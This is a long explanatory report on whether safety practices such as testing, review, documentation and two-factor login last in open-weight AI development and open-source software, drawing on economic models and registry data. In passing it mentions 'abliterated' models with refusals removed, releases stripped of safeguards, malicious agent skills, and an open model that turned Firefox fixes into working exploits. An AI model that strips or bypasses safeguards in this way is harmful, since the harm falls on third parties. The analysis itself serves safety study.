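# Can safety practices survive in AI development outside the large labs?

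## Who builds AI outside the large labs, and what is a safety practice?

A few large companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models and keep them on their own computers. Customers send requests over the internet, and the company can monitor those requests, change the model or cut a customer off. Other developers release open-weight models, which means anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds. Small companies, volunteers and hobbyists use these models to build other models, agents and products. No common authority oversees them, and they often work in a hurry.

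The large labs have safety staff, written procedures and managers who can hold back a release. Most small developers have none of these, yet their products reach the same public. They may still have safety practices, which are repeated actions meant to prevent or limit harm, such as testing a model before release or having a colleague read a change before it goes live. Which practices last when no boss insists on them or when time is short depends a good deal on who is building and what they receive from the people before them.

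### The development chain

A pharmacist, a programmer and a saleswoman might want to sell small pharmacies an AI assistant that reads customers' messages, checks the stock, drafts replies and reorders whatever is running low. With eight months of savings, they could not come close to training a model from scratch, but they would not need to.

Developers outside the large labs begin with an open-weight model, such as one from the Qwen family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Research staff at a well-funded lab build this model. Before releasing it, the lab usually gives it safeguard training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. The lab also usually publishes a model card, a document describing the model's uses, tests and limits.

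The full model does not fit on the team's one graphics card, so the programmer downloads a quantized copy, whose parameters have been rounded to fewer digits so that it needs less memory, from Hugging Face, the largest registry (public catalogue) of AI models. The person who did the rounding rarely works for the lab. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own mid-year figures, reports that the registry held 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, and that Qwen itself had published 54 of them. Constellation Research, quoting the same Hugging Face data, ranked a community account called Unsloth third among the sources of such derived models, behind Qwen and Google.

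Next, the programmer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour. Over a weekend, she trains it on four thousand old pharmacy messages. She is now a downstream developer, someone who builds on a model or code that others made. The model's replies sound much more like a pharmacy's, but she can't tell from the procedure whether it still declines the requests it used to decline.

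At this stage, people are mostly trying to get the model to run. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) read and labelled 662 discussion threads about 38 models on Hugging Face. Access and licensing came up in 137 threads, running and deploying the model in 121, documentation and tutorials in 72, and bias and content moderation in four. People use forums to raise what is broken, so developers may still test for harm, but the counts suggest that they rarely ask one another about it. Liu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning is concentrated on smaller models and that memory shortages drive demand for quantized ones, which matches the pharmacy team's situation.

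A model by itself only produces output. To look up stock and place orders, the team needs an agent, which is a program that runs the model in a loop and connects it to tools such as a mailbox or a database. The programmer takes one from an open-source project. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, may be paid staff or volunteers working in their spare time. She changes a few hundred lines to suit the pharmacies, which creates a fork, an independently developed copy. After that, she gets the maintainers' fixes only if she adds them to her copy herself.

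The agent cannot yet use the wholesaler's ordering system, so the programmer installs an agent skill for it from another registry. An agent skill is a file of instructions for carrying out a task with an agent's tools. She knows only the author's username. (OpenClaw, an open-source agent with a very large following, draws on a public registry of such skills.) The saleswoman then signs up twelve pharmacies, and the product is live.

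A customer who asks the assistant whether two medicines can be taken together knows about none of this. The customer faces a third-party risk, meaning a risk of harm to people who neither built the system nor chose to use it. The person who quantized the model, the agent's maintainers, the skill's author and the team all stand between the customer and the original lab. They have no contracts with one another, and each could reasonably assume that someone else had done the testing.

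Real chains are often more mixed than this one. In the developer survey behind Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% of respondents used open models, 71% closed ones and 50% both. When a team rents a closed model for part of its work, the lab's controls still apply to that part. Some builders are now AI agents. *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's autumn figures by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the registry's new repositories (published folders of files) in September 2026. Agents, tools and the software that connects them made up about 20% of the new applications that Hugging Face could classify, compared with 3% in 2024.

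### How much sharing, and how far behind

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. The registry had 13 million users by the end of 2025, according to its spring review (Hugging Face, 2026). The same review shows that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while industry's fell from around 70% to roughly 37%. Those shares come from Longpre and colleagues' *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Much of the independents' work is quantizing, adapting and redistributing models that labs have released. Qwen alone gained some 180 to 210 derived models a day through the first seven months of 2026, by a count that Constellation Research quoted, and 凤凰网 put the total number of Qwen derivatives above 170,000 by the autumn.

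Most of these models are hardly used. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, reports summer figures from Hugging Face showing that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while 1.5% of repositories, about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. A study that samples models at random will therefore mostly pick ones that few people run, and may make safety practice look worse, or at least less consequential, than it is among the models people use. The concentration of downloads also means that a modest number of careful projects could cover most use. It is less reassuring about misuse, since one determined user could do harm with a dangerous model that few others download.

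Downloads are a rough measure of use. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the registry counts requests for certain files, so an automated test that fetches a model every night adds to the total every night. Still, the October list of trending models suggests that a modified copy can be used far more than the original. The newest model from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had 117,000 downloads, while one outside group's compressed copy had 1.38 million. Four of the thirty models listed had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, terms that advertise a version with its refusals removed.

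Estimates put the models at the head of the chain about three to ten months behind the best closed models. The estimates differ mostly because they use different tests.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | Time to reach earlier frontier scores, 3 December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |
| Epoch AI | An index that merges many benchmarks, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
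| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute | Cyber capabilities, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| *How far behind are open models?* (undated) | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The last row is a reason to distrust the smaller numbers a little, because developers can tune a model to a test they can see. Some gaps are also much wider than an average suggests. On a benchmark of scientific work, for example, 凤凰网 reported 13% for an open DeepSeek model and 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The lag is not clearly shrinking, since Epoch AI had estimated it at about three months in October 2025.

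Even by the longer estimates, small teams have strong tools. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. A capability that a closed lab now restricts with monitoring and account checks will probably be available to everyone, including the pharmacy team, within the year.

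### Six practices and who can order them

The practices that matter along this chain are ordinary ones, and most are older than AI.

| Practice | What somebody does | In a large lab | In a loose network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Tries the product on cases that could go wrong and holds it back if it fails | Managers set the tests and the pass mark | Each developer decides whether to test, and what counts as passing |
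| Independent review | Examines a change or product that someone else made, before others rely on it | The company assigns a reviewer | A maintainer can insist on it within one project |
| Documentation | Writes down uses, tests and known limits | Managers can make it a condition of release | A registry can demand the file, but can hardly check that it is true |
| Secure distribution | Signs files, scans them for malicious code, protects the accounts that publish them | One security team covers everything | A registry can cover what it hosts and no more |
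| Access limits | Restricts who may use a system and what an agent may touch | The lab controls accounts on its own servers | Nobody can recall published weights; a team can still restrict its own agent |
| Incident reporting | Tells the people affected, and the developers upstream, what went wrong | Staff report to one office | Each developer has to find someone to tell |

A large lab can order all six, although people may not carry them out well. It also has no authority outside its own organization. A lab that publishes its weights can test and document them thoroughly beforehand, but once it releases them, it has no say over what the pharmacy team does with them.

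No one in a loose network can require a practice along the whole chain, but some participants have authority over parts of it. Maintainers control their own projects, and registries control their catalogues. Both are gatekeepers, meaning they can refuse a developer something the developer needs. Buyers, insurers and regulators can be gatekeepers too, though many legal duties begin only above thresholds that a team of three may never reach.

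The practices also differ in how many people they need. The pharmacist can write sixty awkward questions about dosage alone in an evening and run them before each update. Review is harder because the only person on the team who reads code is the one who wrote it. Incident reporting is harder still because it depends on someone outside the team. Suppose the ordering skill requests 400 boxes of a medicine when the pharmacy wanted 40. The programmer can fix her own copy, but to warn the other users she has to reach the skill's author, whom she knows only by a username, and the author has to care enough to act.

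Defaults get around some of this. A default is what a tool does unless the user changes it. If the agent project ships with a setting that requires a human to confirm every purchase, the pharmacy team has an access limit without having discussed one, and so does every other team that keeps the default. A default is probably the closest thing a loose network has to an order, though anyone who forks the project can reverse it by changing one line.

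Developers do encounter these issues, though often as obstacles. Among the 1,411 developers in Mozilla's survey, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge in using open models, 24% named maintenance and updates, and 17% named poor documentation. The survey covers firms of every size, so it is weak evidence about three-person teams in particular.

### Four meanings of "survive"

In the example of the pharmacist's sixty questions, someone who asks a year later whether the practice of testing has survived in the project might want to know any of four things.

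One question is whether the practice is present, for example whether the file of questions is in the repository or the model card exists. Researchers can count such things across thousands of projects from public data, which is why much of the evidence is of this kind.

Another issue is whether people follow the practice properly. The test questions might still cover last year's product and leave out the ordering skill, or the programmer might run them and ignore the failures. Somebody has to read the tests and records closely to find out, which limits a study to dozens or hundreds of projects.

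The practice may also be sound when work is slow but lapse when work speeds up or someone copies the project. If a chain of forty pharmacies wants the product by Friday, the developers may not run the questions on Thursday. If a stranger forks the code for veterinary clinics, they get the questions without the pharmacist who knew why question 31 was there. Only observing the practice over time, or across a project and its forks, can show whether it continues.

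The last question, and the most important one for customers, is whether the practice reduces harm. Answering it requires a record of harms and a comparison with similar products whose makers did not test them. Small AI projects seldom keep such a record, so for most practices the answer must come from older fields or from reasoning about how the practice would reduce harm.

A safety practice can survive in one sense but not in another. A test file that everyone keeps and no one reads has survived as a file, and it may do harm if the pharmacies take comfort from it. A team can also drop its formal review while the pharmacist goes on reading every tenth reply out of habit and catches the same errors, though the practice would seem to have decayed if judged by the number of documents.

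### Decentralization and urgency

Decentralization and urgency both put pressure on safety practices outside the large labs, and people tend to conflate them. Decentralization means that many people decide separately and none can compel the others. Urgency means that while a developer waits, a rival may launch, savings may run out, or, in some emergencies, people may die.

The pharmacy team faces both decentralization and time pressure, but either can occur without the other. A volunteer project that has maintained the same library for fifteen years is decentralized but under little time pressure. A wartime weapons factory is in a great hurry but has a clear chain of command.

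Decentralization and urgency should also undermine safety practices in different ways. Under decentralization, a practice fails because it is nobody's job, or because the person who would bear the burden isn't the one who benefits, and more time would not help much. Under urgency, someone has the job but skips it, and extending the deadline might be enough to fix that. A remedy for one problem may therefore be useless against the other. For example, a rule that every change needs a second reader does nothing in a project with one active member, even if the schedule is relaxed.

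There is some direct evidence that open AI development is hurried. Hugging Face's spring review put the average period of engagement with an open model at about six weeks, with the peak almost immediately after release. A three-week outside review would take up half of that period. But the pressure is uneven, and it is heaviest on those who build with the newest models. In The AI Wire's summary of the summer figures, 13 of the 25 most downloaded models dated from 2022 and none from 2026, so much daily use is of small, old models that nobody is rushing to replace.

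Most of the evidence covers one of the two pressures without the other. Studies of open-source security and risky hobbies show mainly what people do without a common authority, usually at their own pace. Wartime engineering shows what institutions do when time is short and someone is in command. Neither kind of evidence shows how the pressures combine, and their effects may not simply add up. Haste could do more harm in a loose network, where no one has the power to call a halt, or less, because a developer who dislikes the pace can keep a slower fork. Cases with both pressures, such as the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19 and the boom around OpenClaw, most closely resemble the pharmacy team's position, but when a practice lapses in one of them, it is hard to tell which pressure caused the lapse.

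## Why would a team keep a safety practice that nobody enforces?

The pharmacist's sixty test questions cost her an evening, and nobody would have stopped the launch if she had stayed at home. A simple model of her choice compares what a practice costs the team with what the team gets back. The team adopts the practice when

b + qL > c

Here b is the private benefit to the team, such as fewer support calls, and c is what the team gives up to follow the practice. L is the expected harm to anyone, including the team, that the practice prevents, and q is the team's share of that harm. b, L and c have to be in the same unit, such as hours of work.

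Suppose a thorough check of the ordering skill takes 10 hours and avoids 100 hours of expected harm, of which the team would bear 5%. The check has no other private benefit, so b = 0. The team skips it because it would spend 10 hours to save itself 5, although everyone together would be 90 hours better off with the check. If somebody then automates the check so that it takes 1 hour, the team will run it to save 5 hours, even if its members are no more conscientious than before.

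Urgency raises c, because an hour may matter far more to the team in the week before a big contract than in a quiet month. If the deadline makes each hour worth six ordinary ones, c rises to 6 for the automated check and the team drops it again. A ten-minute check would have a c of only 1, so the team would keep it. Urgency may also shrink the other side of the inequality, since harm that arrives in a year matters little to a team that may not exist by then. In a real emergency, delay also harms the people waiting for help, so dropping a slow check can be the right decision for everyone.

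People seldom do this arithmetic, and many test their work out of pride or conscience. The model is more useful if b includes only benefits that an outsider could observe, such as sales or fewer faults. If b also included pride and conscience, the model would fit anything, because we could explain any team's testing by saying its b must have been high enough. Under the narrower definition, a volunteer who spends every weekend testing software for strangers is evidence against the model.

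### Other people's carelessness

The inequality applies to each team separately, but the pharmacy team's product also depends on what everyone before it did. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, analyses how self-interested people behave when they share such a system, using a city wall as the example. In the total-effort case, the wall's strength depends on the sum of the builders' work. In the weakest-link case, the wall protects the city only as well as its lowest point does, so only the smallest effort counts. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

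Each person chooses an effort x to maximize P(F)v − kx. P is the probability that the system works, v is the value of a working system to that person, k is that person's cost per unit of effort, and F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts. When efforts add up, a person keeps working until the benefit of one more unit equals k, so that vP′(F) = k. The person with the highest ratio of v to k wants the most effort and supplies all of it, while the others free ride. The result is the same in the best-shot case, where F is the maximum. In the weakest-link case, where F is the minimum, any effort above the lowest in the group is wasted, so the person with the lowest ratio sets the level for everybody.

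The difference can be large. If P = 1 − e^(−F), for instance, a developer with a ratio of r will work until the system's reliability is 1 − 1/r. With three developers whose ratios are 20, 5 and 2, the system works 95% of the time if their efforts add up or only the largest effort counts, and 50% of the time if only the smallest counts.

An open AI network contains all three cases. Finding faults in a popular agent's code is roughly a total-effort case. A malware scanner is a best-shot case, because one good scanner that everybody can copy is enough. The chain behind the pharmacy assistant is closer to a weakest-link case, since one malicious skill can make everyone else's care useless. Varian shows that adding people with differing costs makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less so, because a larger group is more likely to include both very keen and very careless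 people. Open development should therefore be good at finding faults in shared code and bad at keeping malicious skills out of a chain.

When safety depends on the weakest team, small risks add up across many teams. If each of 200 independent teams has a 1% chance of a serious omission, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Cutting each team's chance to 0.1% lowers that to 18%. Getting it below 10% would require each team's chance to be below about 1 in 1,900.

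That 87% matters only if a single omission can hurt everybody, for example when a compromised skill spreads through a registry. If an omission hurts only the team's own customers, the expected number of omissions, two, is the better guide. Real teams also don't fail independently. Two hundred teams that install the same agent share its faults, so at least one failure is less likely, but many teams may fail at once.

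Careful teams also have a reason to relax when they see careless ones, because their extra effort doesn't make the group any safer. A weakest-link group can therefore settle at any level of effort from zero up to the most its least motivated member would accept. Varian notes that a legal standard of due care can give people a common level to aim for, and a published norm might partly do the same.

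### One developer can decide for everybody

Some problems would remain even if everyone had better motives. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who care only about the common good. Any of them can take an action that affects everyone, and each acts on a private estimate of its value. Because the estimates contain errors and the most optimistic person's estimate decides whether the action is taken, harmful actions happen too often, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction has probably paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

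If p is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for the 200 teams. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the action's true value is −1 and the errors in people's estimates of it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, which makes p about 16%. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and would be 97% with twenty.

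In open AI development, publishing a model without its safeguards is a likely example. Even if a thousand developers think a particular release is unwise, one who disagrees can publish it, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The formula can't be used to determine whether the release is harmful, which developers often disagree about.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people become less ready to act alone when several of them could each take the same action. They can pool their information, defer to a vote or an institution, or demand a higher estimated value before acting. In one example, where good and bad actions are equally common, the right threshold for that estimate is 0.54 when two people could act and 1 when four could. American microbiologists acted collectively in 1974, when they halted recombinant DNA research until scientists agreed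 on guidelines at a conference the next year. Those microbiologists could find one another and meet, whereas many AI developers know each other only by username.

The principle's proposers admit that it could discourage mavericks and whistleblowers, who have done a great deal of good. Under a strict reading, Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession and defends unilateral action on the historical record. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse doesn't afflict everyone, since a person who allows for it can avoid it. Both objections have some force here. People who are free to remove a safeguard are also free to publish a scanner or disclose a flaw that the maintainers would prefer to ignore. The curse is probably most serious for releases that are both dangerous and irreversible.

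### How practices wear away

A team can also lose a practice that it intends to keep. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite known problems with the O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets. All seven crew members died. Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking rules, but she reports in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997) that they had followed every launch rule.

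When engineers first found unexpected damage to the seals, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and recommended flying again. That judgement became the precedent for the next one. By mid-1985 the seals were eroding on every flight, and the engineers took this as confirming that they understood the problem. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept as normal what they first saw as a sign of danger.

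Haste also caused problems the night before the launch. The contractor's engineers were worried about the cold and set themselves a deadline so that NASA could cancel before fuelling began. They divided up the charts and never reviewed them together. In the charts, they recommended against launching below 53°F but included data suggesting that the seals would hold at 30°F. NASA's managers attacked the analysis, and the contractor's managers reversed the recommendation.

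In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam struck its wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) applied Vaughan's term, "normalization of deviance," to both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls a woman at a NASA lunch saying in tears, "I can't believe we did this again."

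A team can only guess at L in the inequality, and it is likely to lower its guess each time it skips the practice and nothing goes wrong. Suppose that skipping the sixty questions causes serious harm in one release out of a hundred. A team that skips them ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing no harm, and may well conclude that it never needed them. Vaughan could trace the change at NASA afterwards because it had written standards and formal risk assessments, but a team of three may never have written its standard down. Forks could make matters worse, because a developer who copies a project is likely to start from its current tolerance for failure.

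*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives a more general account of the drift. Work must not bankrupt the organization, exhaust the staff or become unsafe. Managers press for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move the work towards the limit of safe operation. Extra layers of protection can hide this movement, because nothing visible happens when one layer lapses. Whether the lapse is dangerous depends on which other layers people have let go. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, people responsible for its design, cargo, schedule and crew had each tried to save money or time without seeing the combined effect.

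The pharmacy chain has the same structure, with the added difficulty that its members work for different companies. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift, which suggests the mechanism is coherent but doesn't show how common it is. Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins will last, because people adapt to them, and thinks safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps up the pressure. The more promising remedy is to make the limit visible to the people working near it. In software, that might be a test that blocks the programmer's update and shows her the dangerous order.

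### Rules without a ruler

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many groups that maintain burdensome rules without a central authority, so voluntary safety may be less fragile than these theories suggest. Ostrom studied commons, which are resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems that many people use and nobody can easily fence off. Standard theory predicted that each user would take too much, but 18 of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems that Ostrom's group examined performed well, a higher share than among government-run ones, and 33 of 44 groups of inshore fishers had their own rules about who could fish where.

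Laboratory experiments helped show when this happens. Anonymous players who could not talk overused a shared resource, much as the theory predicted. When players could fine one another but not talk, they did it so often that the fines consumed much of the gain. Players who talked and then chose their own system of fines earned about 90% of the possible maximum.

Ostrom identified conditions that long-lasting commons tend to share. A single AI project with active maintainers can meet most of them, but the open network as a whole meets few.

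| Ostrom's condition | One project with active maintainers | The open network |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Yes, for who may approve changes | No, anyone can download and publish |
| Rules that fit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Often | Partly: teams choose their own rules, but testers bear costs for strangers |
| A say in making the rules | Often | Partly: people can discuss norms but cannot bind one another |
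| Monitoring by members, or by people who answer to them | Yes, for published changes | Partly: files are visible, private testing and use are not |
| Sanctions that start small and grow | Yes, from a rejected change to a ban | No, except where a gatekeeper has something to withhold |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Usually, through the maintainers | No common forum |
| Outside recognition of the right to make rules | Mostly | Mostly |
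| Small groups nested within larger ones | Sometimes, under a foundation | Partly, through registries |

Sanctions can reach beyond a single project. The makers of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, block unsafe forks from using their servers. This works because the forks' users want access to the servers, so a developer who needs nothing from the original project can ignore the threat.

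More fundamentally, farmers who neglect a canal damage their own crops as well as their neighbours', so their q is high, whereas a developer who ships an untested agent may mostly endanger strangers. Those strangers have no vote in the project and often cannot tell that anything went wrong. Farmers also expect to live beside each other for decades, while AI developers may soon move on to another model or project. Ostrom's evidence is good reason for optimism about a stable project or a well-run registry, but gives much less reason for optimism about the network as a whole, especially where the harm falls on outsiders.

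### Predictions

Practices that a tool carries out by default should outlast those that each developer has to choose, because defaults take almost no effort. They also reach careless teams, which matter most when overall safety depends on the least careful team. Safetensors, a model file format that cannot carry hidden code, is a good test case. Defaults that keep interrupting people should do worse, because they take more effort to keep. The prediction is wrong if developers routinely switch off even unobtrusive defaults.

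Even without enforcement, teams will probably keep the practices that protect themselves, such as backing up their code, securing the accounts that hold their money and testing for crashes that would lose them customers.

If the inequality is right, practices that mainly reduce risks to third parties, such as testing for misuse, checking for bias and reporting incidents to outsiders, will be less common, and teams will drop them first when facing a deadline. If small teams test for harm to outsiders as often as they test for crashes, the inequality omits something important about their motives.

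Gatekeepers can probably influence safety practices when they can refuse developers something valuable and check whether developers did what they asked. A registry that only checks whether a model card exists will probably get many model cards and little additional testing. Courts face a related problem because, as Varian shows, making people pay for failures regardless of how careful they were is generally not enough in a weakest-link system. The law has to set a standard of care and penalize those who fall below it, which is possible only if someone can identify the developer.

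Human review should suffer most when the number of changes grows faster than the number of reviewers. A maintainer with ten hours a week can spend half an hour on each of 20 changes, but only three minutes on each of 200. Either a queue forms or the maintainer approves changes with less examination. Adding reviewers may not help. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that people who share a task can free ride on one another until the system is less reliable than before. For example, one reviewer who catches 90% of faults misses 10%, while two who relax and each independently catch 60% together miss 16%. The prediction about workload is wrong if reviewers keep catching the same share of faults as they take on more changes.

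## Which security practices did open-source projects adopt, and did they help?

Open-source programmers have built on strangers' code for decades, mostly without a common boss, so their records can be used to test these predictions on a very large scale. They share code through registries in units called packages, and a package usually needs other packages, called its dependencies, to run. Most of the research covers npm, the JavaScript registry owned by GitHub, and PyPI, the Python registry, which the non-profit Python Software Foundation runs with volunteers and a few staff.

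### What an automated score can see

Researchers can't interview the owners of a million packages, so they use OpenSSF Scorecard, a free program that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, launched in November 2020. Scorecard runs 18 checks on a project's public repository on GitHub, the site where most open-source developers keep their code, and scores each check from 0 to 10. The total is a weighted average in which a check for a critical risk counts four times as much as one for a low risk.

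The checks detect traces of a practice. For code review, Scorecard looks for a setting that requires a reviewer. If there is none, it looks through the last 30 changes for a recorded approval or a merge by someone other than the change's author. For a security policy, it looks for a file named SECURITY.md. For fuzz testing (feeding a program random input to find faults), it checks whether the project is listed by a single service, OSS-Fuzz.

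Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues (2022), in *OpenSSF Scorecard*, collected scores for 832,422 npm packages and 191,483 PyPI packages, then examined 50 repositories by hand for each check. They found that the Scorecard tool rated some projects too high and others too low. Empty repositories scored 10 for avoiding dangerous automation because they had no automation. The tool missed the licences of 12 of the 50 projects in the licence sample because they were in unexpected files, and 11 of the 50 in the security-policy sample had their instructions for reporting flaws somewhere other than SECURITY.md.

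With those errors in mind, adoption in 2022 looked low. About 31% of npm packages and 35% of PyPI packages showed some sign of code review. Around 10% in each registry protected their main branch, so GitHub blocked certain changes to the official copy of the code, and about 3% had the policy file.

Scorecard also gives a score of −1 when it cannot determine whether a project follows a practice, and counting these scores as failures can badly distort the results. On signed releases, 97.5% of npm packages got −1 and only 2.5% got 0. Scorecard looked for signatures on GitHub, but most of these developers publish through the npm registry, so the check shows very little about how many of them sign their releases.

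Even an accurate score would mostly show that a practice is present. Scorecard can detect an approval but not whether the reviewer read the change. Its results on review are also not useful for a project with one maintainer.

### Did projects with higher scores have fewer vulnerabilities?

*Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) is the largest attempt to connect these scores to results. The study started with 2.1 million npm packages and kept those that had a GitHub repository not shared with other packages, at least one dependency, and at least one other package relying on them, which left 146,951 packages with scores. The filter removed the many packages that no other package relied on, which makes the findings more relevant to software people use.

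Zahan and Williams measured three outcomes. The first was the number of open vulnerabilities in a package and its dependencies, meaning publicly known flaws that an attacker might exploit. The median package had one. The second was the time to update, which is how long a package kept using an outdated dependency after a newer version came out. It averaged 634 days. The third was the time to remediate, which is the same delay when the newer version fixed a known vulnerability. It averaged 1,085 days, almost three years, although only about 22,000 packages had the data for this measure.

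Zahan and Williams first used regression to estimate how each outcome changed with the total score, holding five variables constant: the number of contributions, downloads, and direct dependencies, and the repository's age and size. They also used propensity score matching, because high-scoring projects tend to differ from the rest on those variables. They used the same five variables to estimate how likely each project was to have an above-median score. Then they paired each high-scoring project with a low-scoring one that had been about equally likely to score high, and compared the outcomes.

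| Outcome | Regression, per extra point of score | Matched comparison, high against low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Open vulnerabilities | −1.4 (fewer) | −1.9 (fewer) |
| Time to update | −0.2 (shorter) | −0.5 (shorter) |
| Time to remediate | −0.1 (shorter) | +74.7 (longer) |

The first two results have the same direction across methods, but the remediation result differs. When Zahan and Williams split the remediation data into subgroups, high scores were associated with faster fixes in larger, newer, more popular projects and with slower fixes in small, old projects with few contributors. They suggest that small projects struggle with the overhead of security practices. If so, a team of three could have the same problem, because time spent on one practice may leave less for another.

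The sizes of the effects are less certain than their directions. Zahan and Williams read the −1.4 as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities per point, but their regression uses a logarithmic scale, where −1.4 would normally mean a fall of about 75%. If the matched result for updating is in days, the difference is half a day out of 634, which is negligible. The link between scores and vulnerabilities is also partly circular, because Scorecard's total normally includes a check for unfixed vulnerabilities, so a project with many of them loses points.

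The results for individual practices avoid this problem, and they are more mixed. Projects that were well maintained had fewer open vulnerabilities, as did those with branch protection. Projects with more code review had more of them, and took longer to update. Zahan and Williams think reviewers bring more flaws to light, which is plausible for a project's own code. It doesn't explain the flaws in dependencies, which other people usually find, or the slower updates. Updates that sit waiting for a reviewer might explain both. (The result for pinning, or fixing the exact version of each dependency, deserves little weight, because 72% of the scores were inconclusive and the analysis counted them as non-adoption.)

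An earlier study, *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite of the headline result. Among 2,422 npm and PyPI packages, those with higher security scores had more vulnerabilities, by about half a vulnerability per point. The score explained only 4% of the variation in vulnerability counts between packages.

People search popular projects more thoroughly for flaws, which could easily produce that result. Every package in the sample had at least one reported vulnerability, and the average package had 72 million downloads in a year. Suppose a careful project contains 10 flaws and a careless one contains 20. Millions of people use the careful project, so outsiders search it thoroughly and report six flaws. Hardly anyone examines the careless one, and only two of its flaws are reported. The careful project has three times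 as many reported flaws even though it has half as many real ones.

Software can have far more flaws than are publicly reported. Zahan and colleagues cite a test of OpenMRS, a medical records system, in which researchers using five techniques found 1,047 vulnerabilities when the public list had 11. The 2022 study also did not control for popularity or team size, and it compared scores based partly on the previous 90 days with vulnerabilities from a package's whole life.

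The 2025 study fixed several of these faults and is the better evidence. But it looked at projects at only one point in time, so it can't show whether a practice came before the improvement. Its matching also couldn't account for money, skill or how careful a maintainer is in general. The study gives decent grounds for preferring a high-scoring package to a low-scoring one, but much weaker grounds for thinking that a careless project would become safer by adding the files and settings that raise its Scorecard score.

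### What happened when login rules became compulsory

Registries have changed their rules on known dates, which makes it easier to see what drives adoption. The clearest case is two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone app or a hardware key. A thief with only the password then can't publish malicious code under a trusted name. A maintainer spends a few minutes on it and has one more thing to avoid losing, while much of the benefit goes to strangers who install the package. The adoption inequality therefore predicts that few maintainers would adopt it voluntarily.

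Few open-source developers adopted two-factor authentication while it was optional. PyPI introduced it in May 2019 with a grant from the Open Technology Fund, according to Durbin's *Use two-factor auth to improve your PyPI account's security* (2019). Four years later, 38,248 users had enrolled, out of 704,458 accounts, according to Vumetric's *PyPI Implements Mandatory Two-Factor Authentication for Project Owners* (2023). In May 2022, GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer* put adoption at 16.5% of active GitHub users and 6.44% of npm users.

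| Site | Before the general rule | When it became compulsory | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 16.5% of active users (May 2022) | In stages from March 2023, for people who contribute code | Nearly 95% of contributors who received the requirement in 2023 |
| npm | 6.44% of users (May 2022) | In stages during 2022, for maintainers of the most important packages | GitHub's announcements of the rule give no later rate |
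| PyPI | About 5% of all accounts (May 2023) | 1 January 2024, for anyone who uploads or manages a package | About 80% of users who logged in between January and August 2024 |

The later GitHub figure comes from GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024), and the PyPI figure comes from PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer* (2024). The npm rule applied first to the top 100 packages in February 2022 and then to the top 500 that May, according to GitHub's *Enhanced 2FA experience for your npm account* (2022). By December it covered packages with over a million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependents, according to GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2022).

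PyPI's two percentages have different bases, because many of its accounts are dormant or belong to people who publish nothing. The number of enrolled users is a safer comparison, and it rose from 38,248 to over 140,000 in about 15 months. GitHub also reported that the number of active contributors using two-factor login rose by 54%. Years of encouragement had persuaded only a small minority to enroll, but most of the people covered by the rule did so when uploads were refused without it. Changes this large are hard to attribute to anything but the rule.

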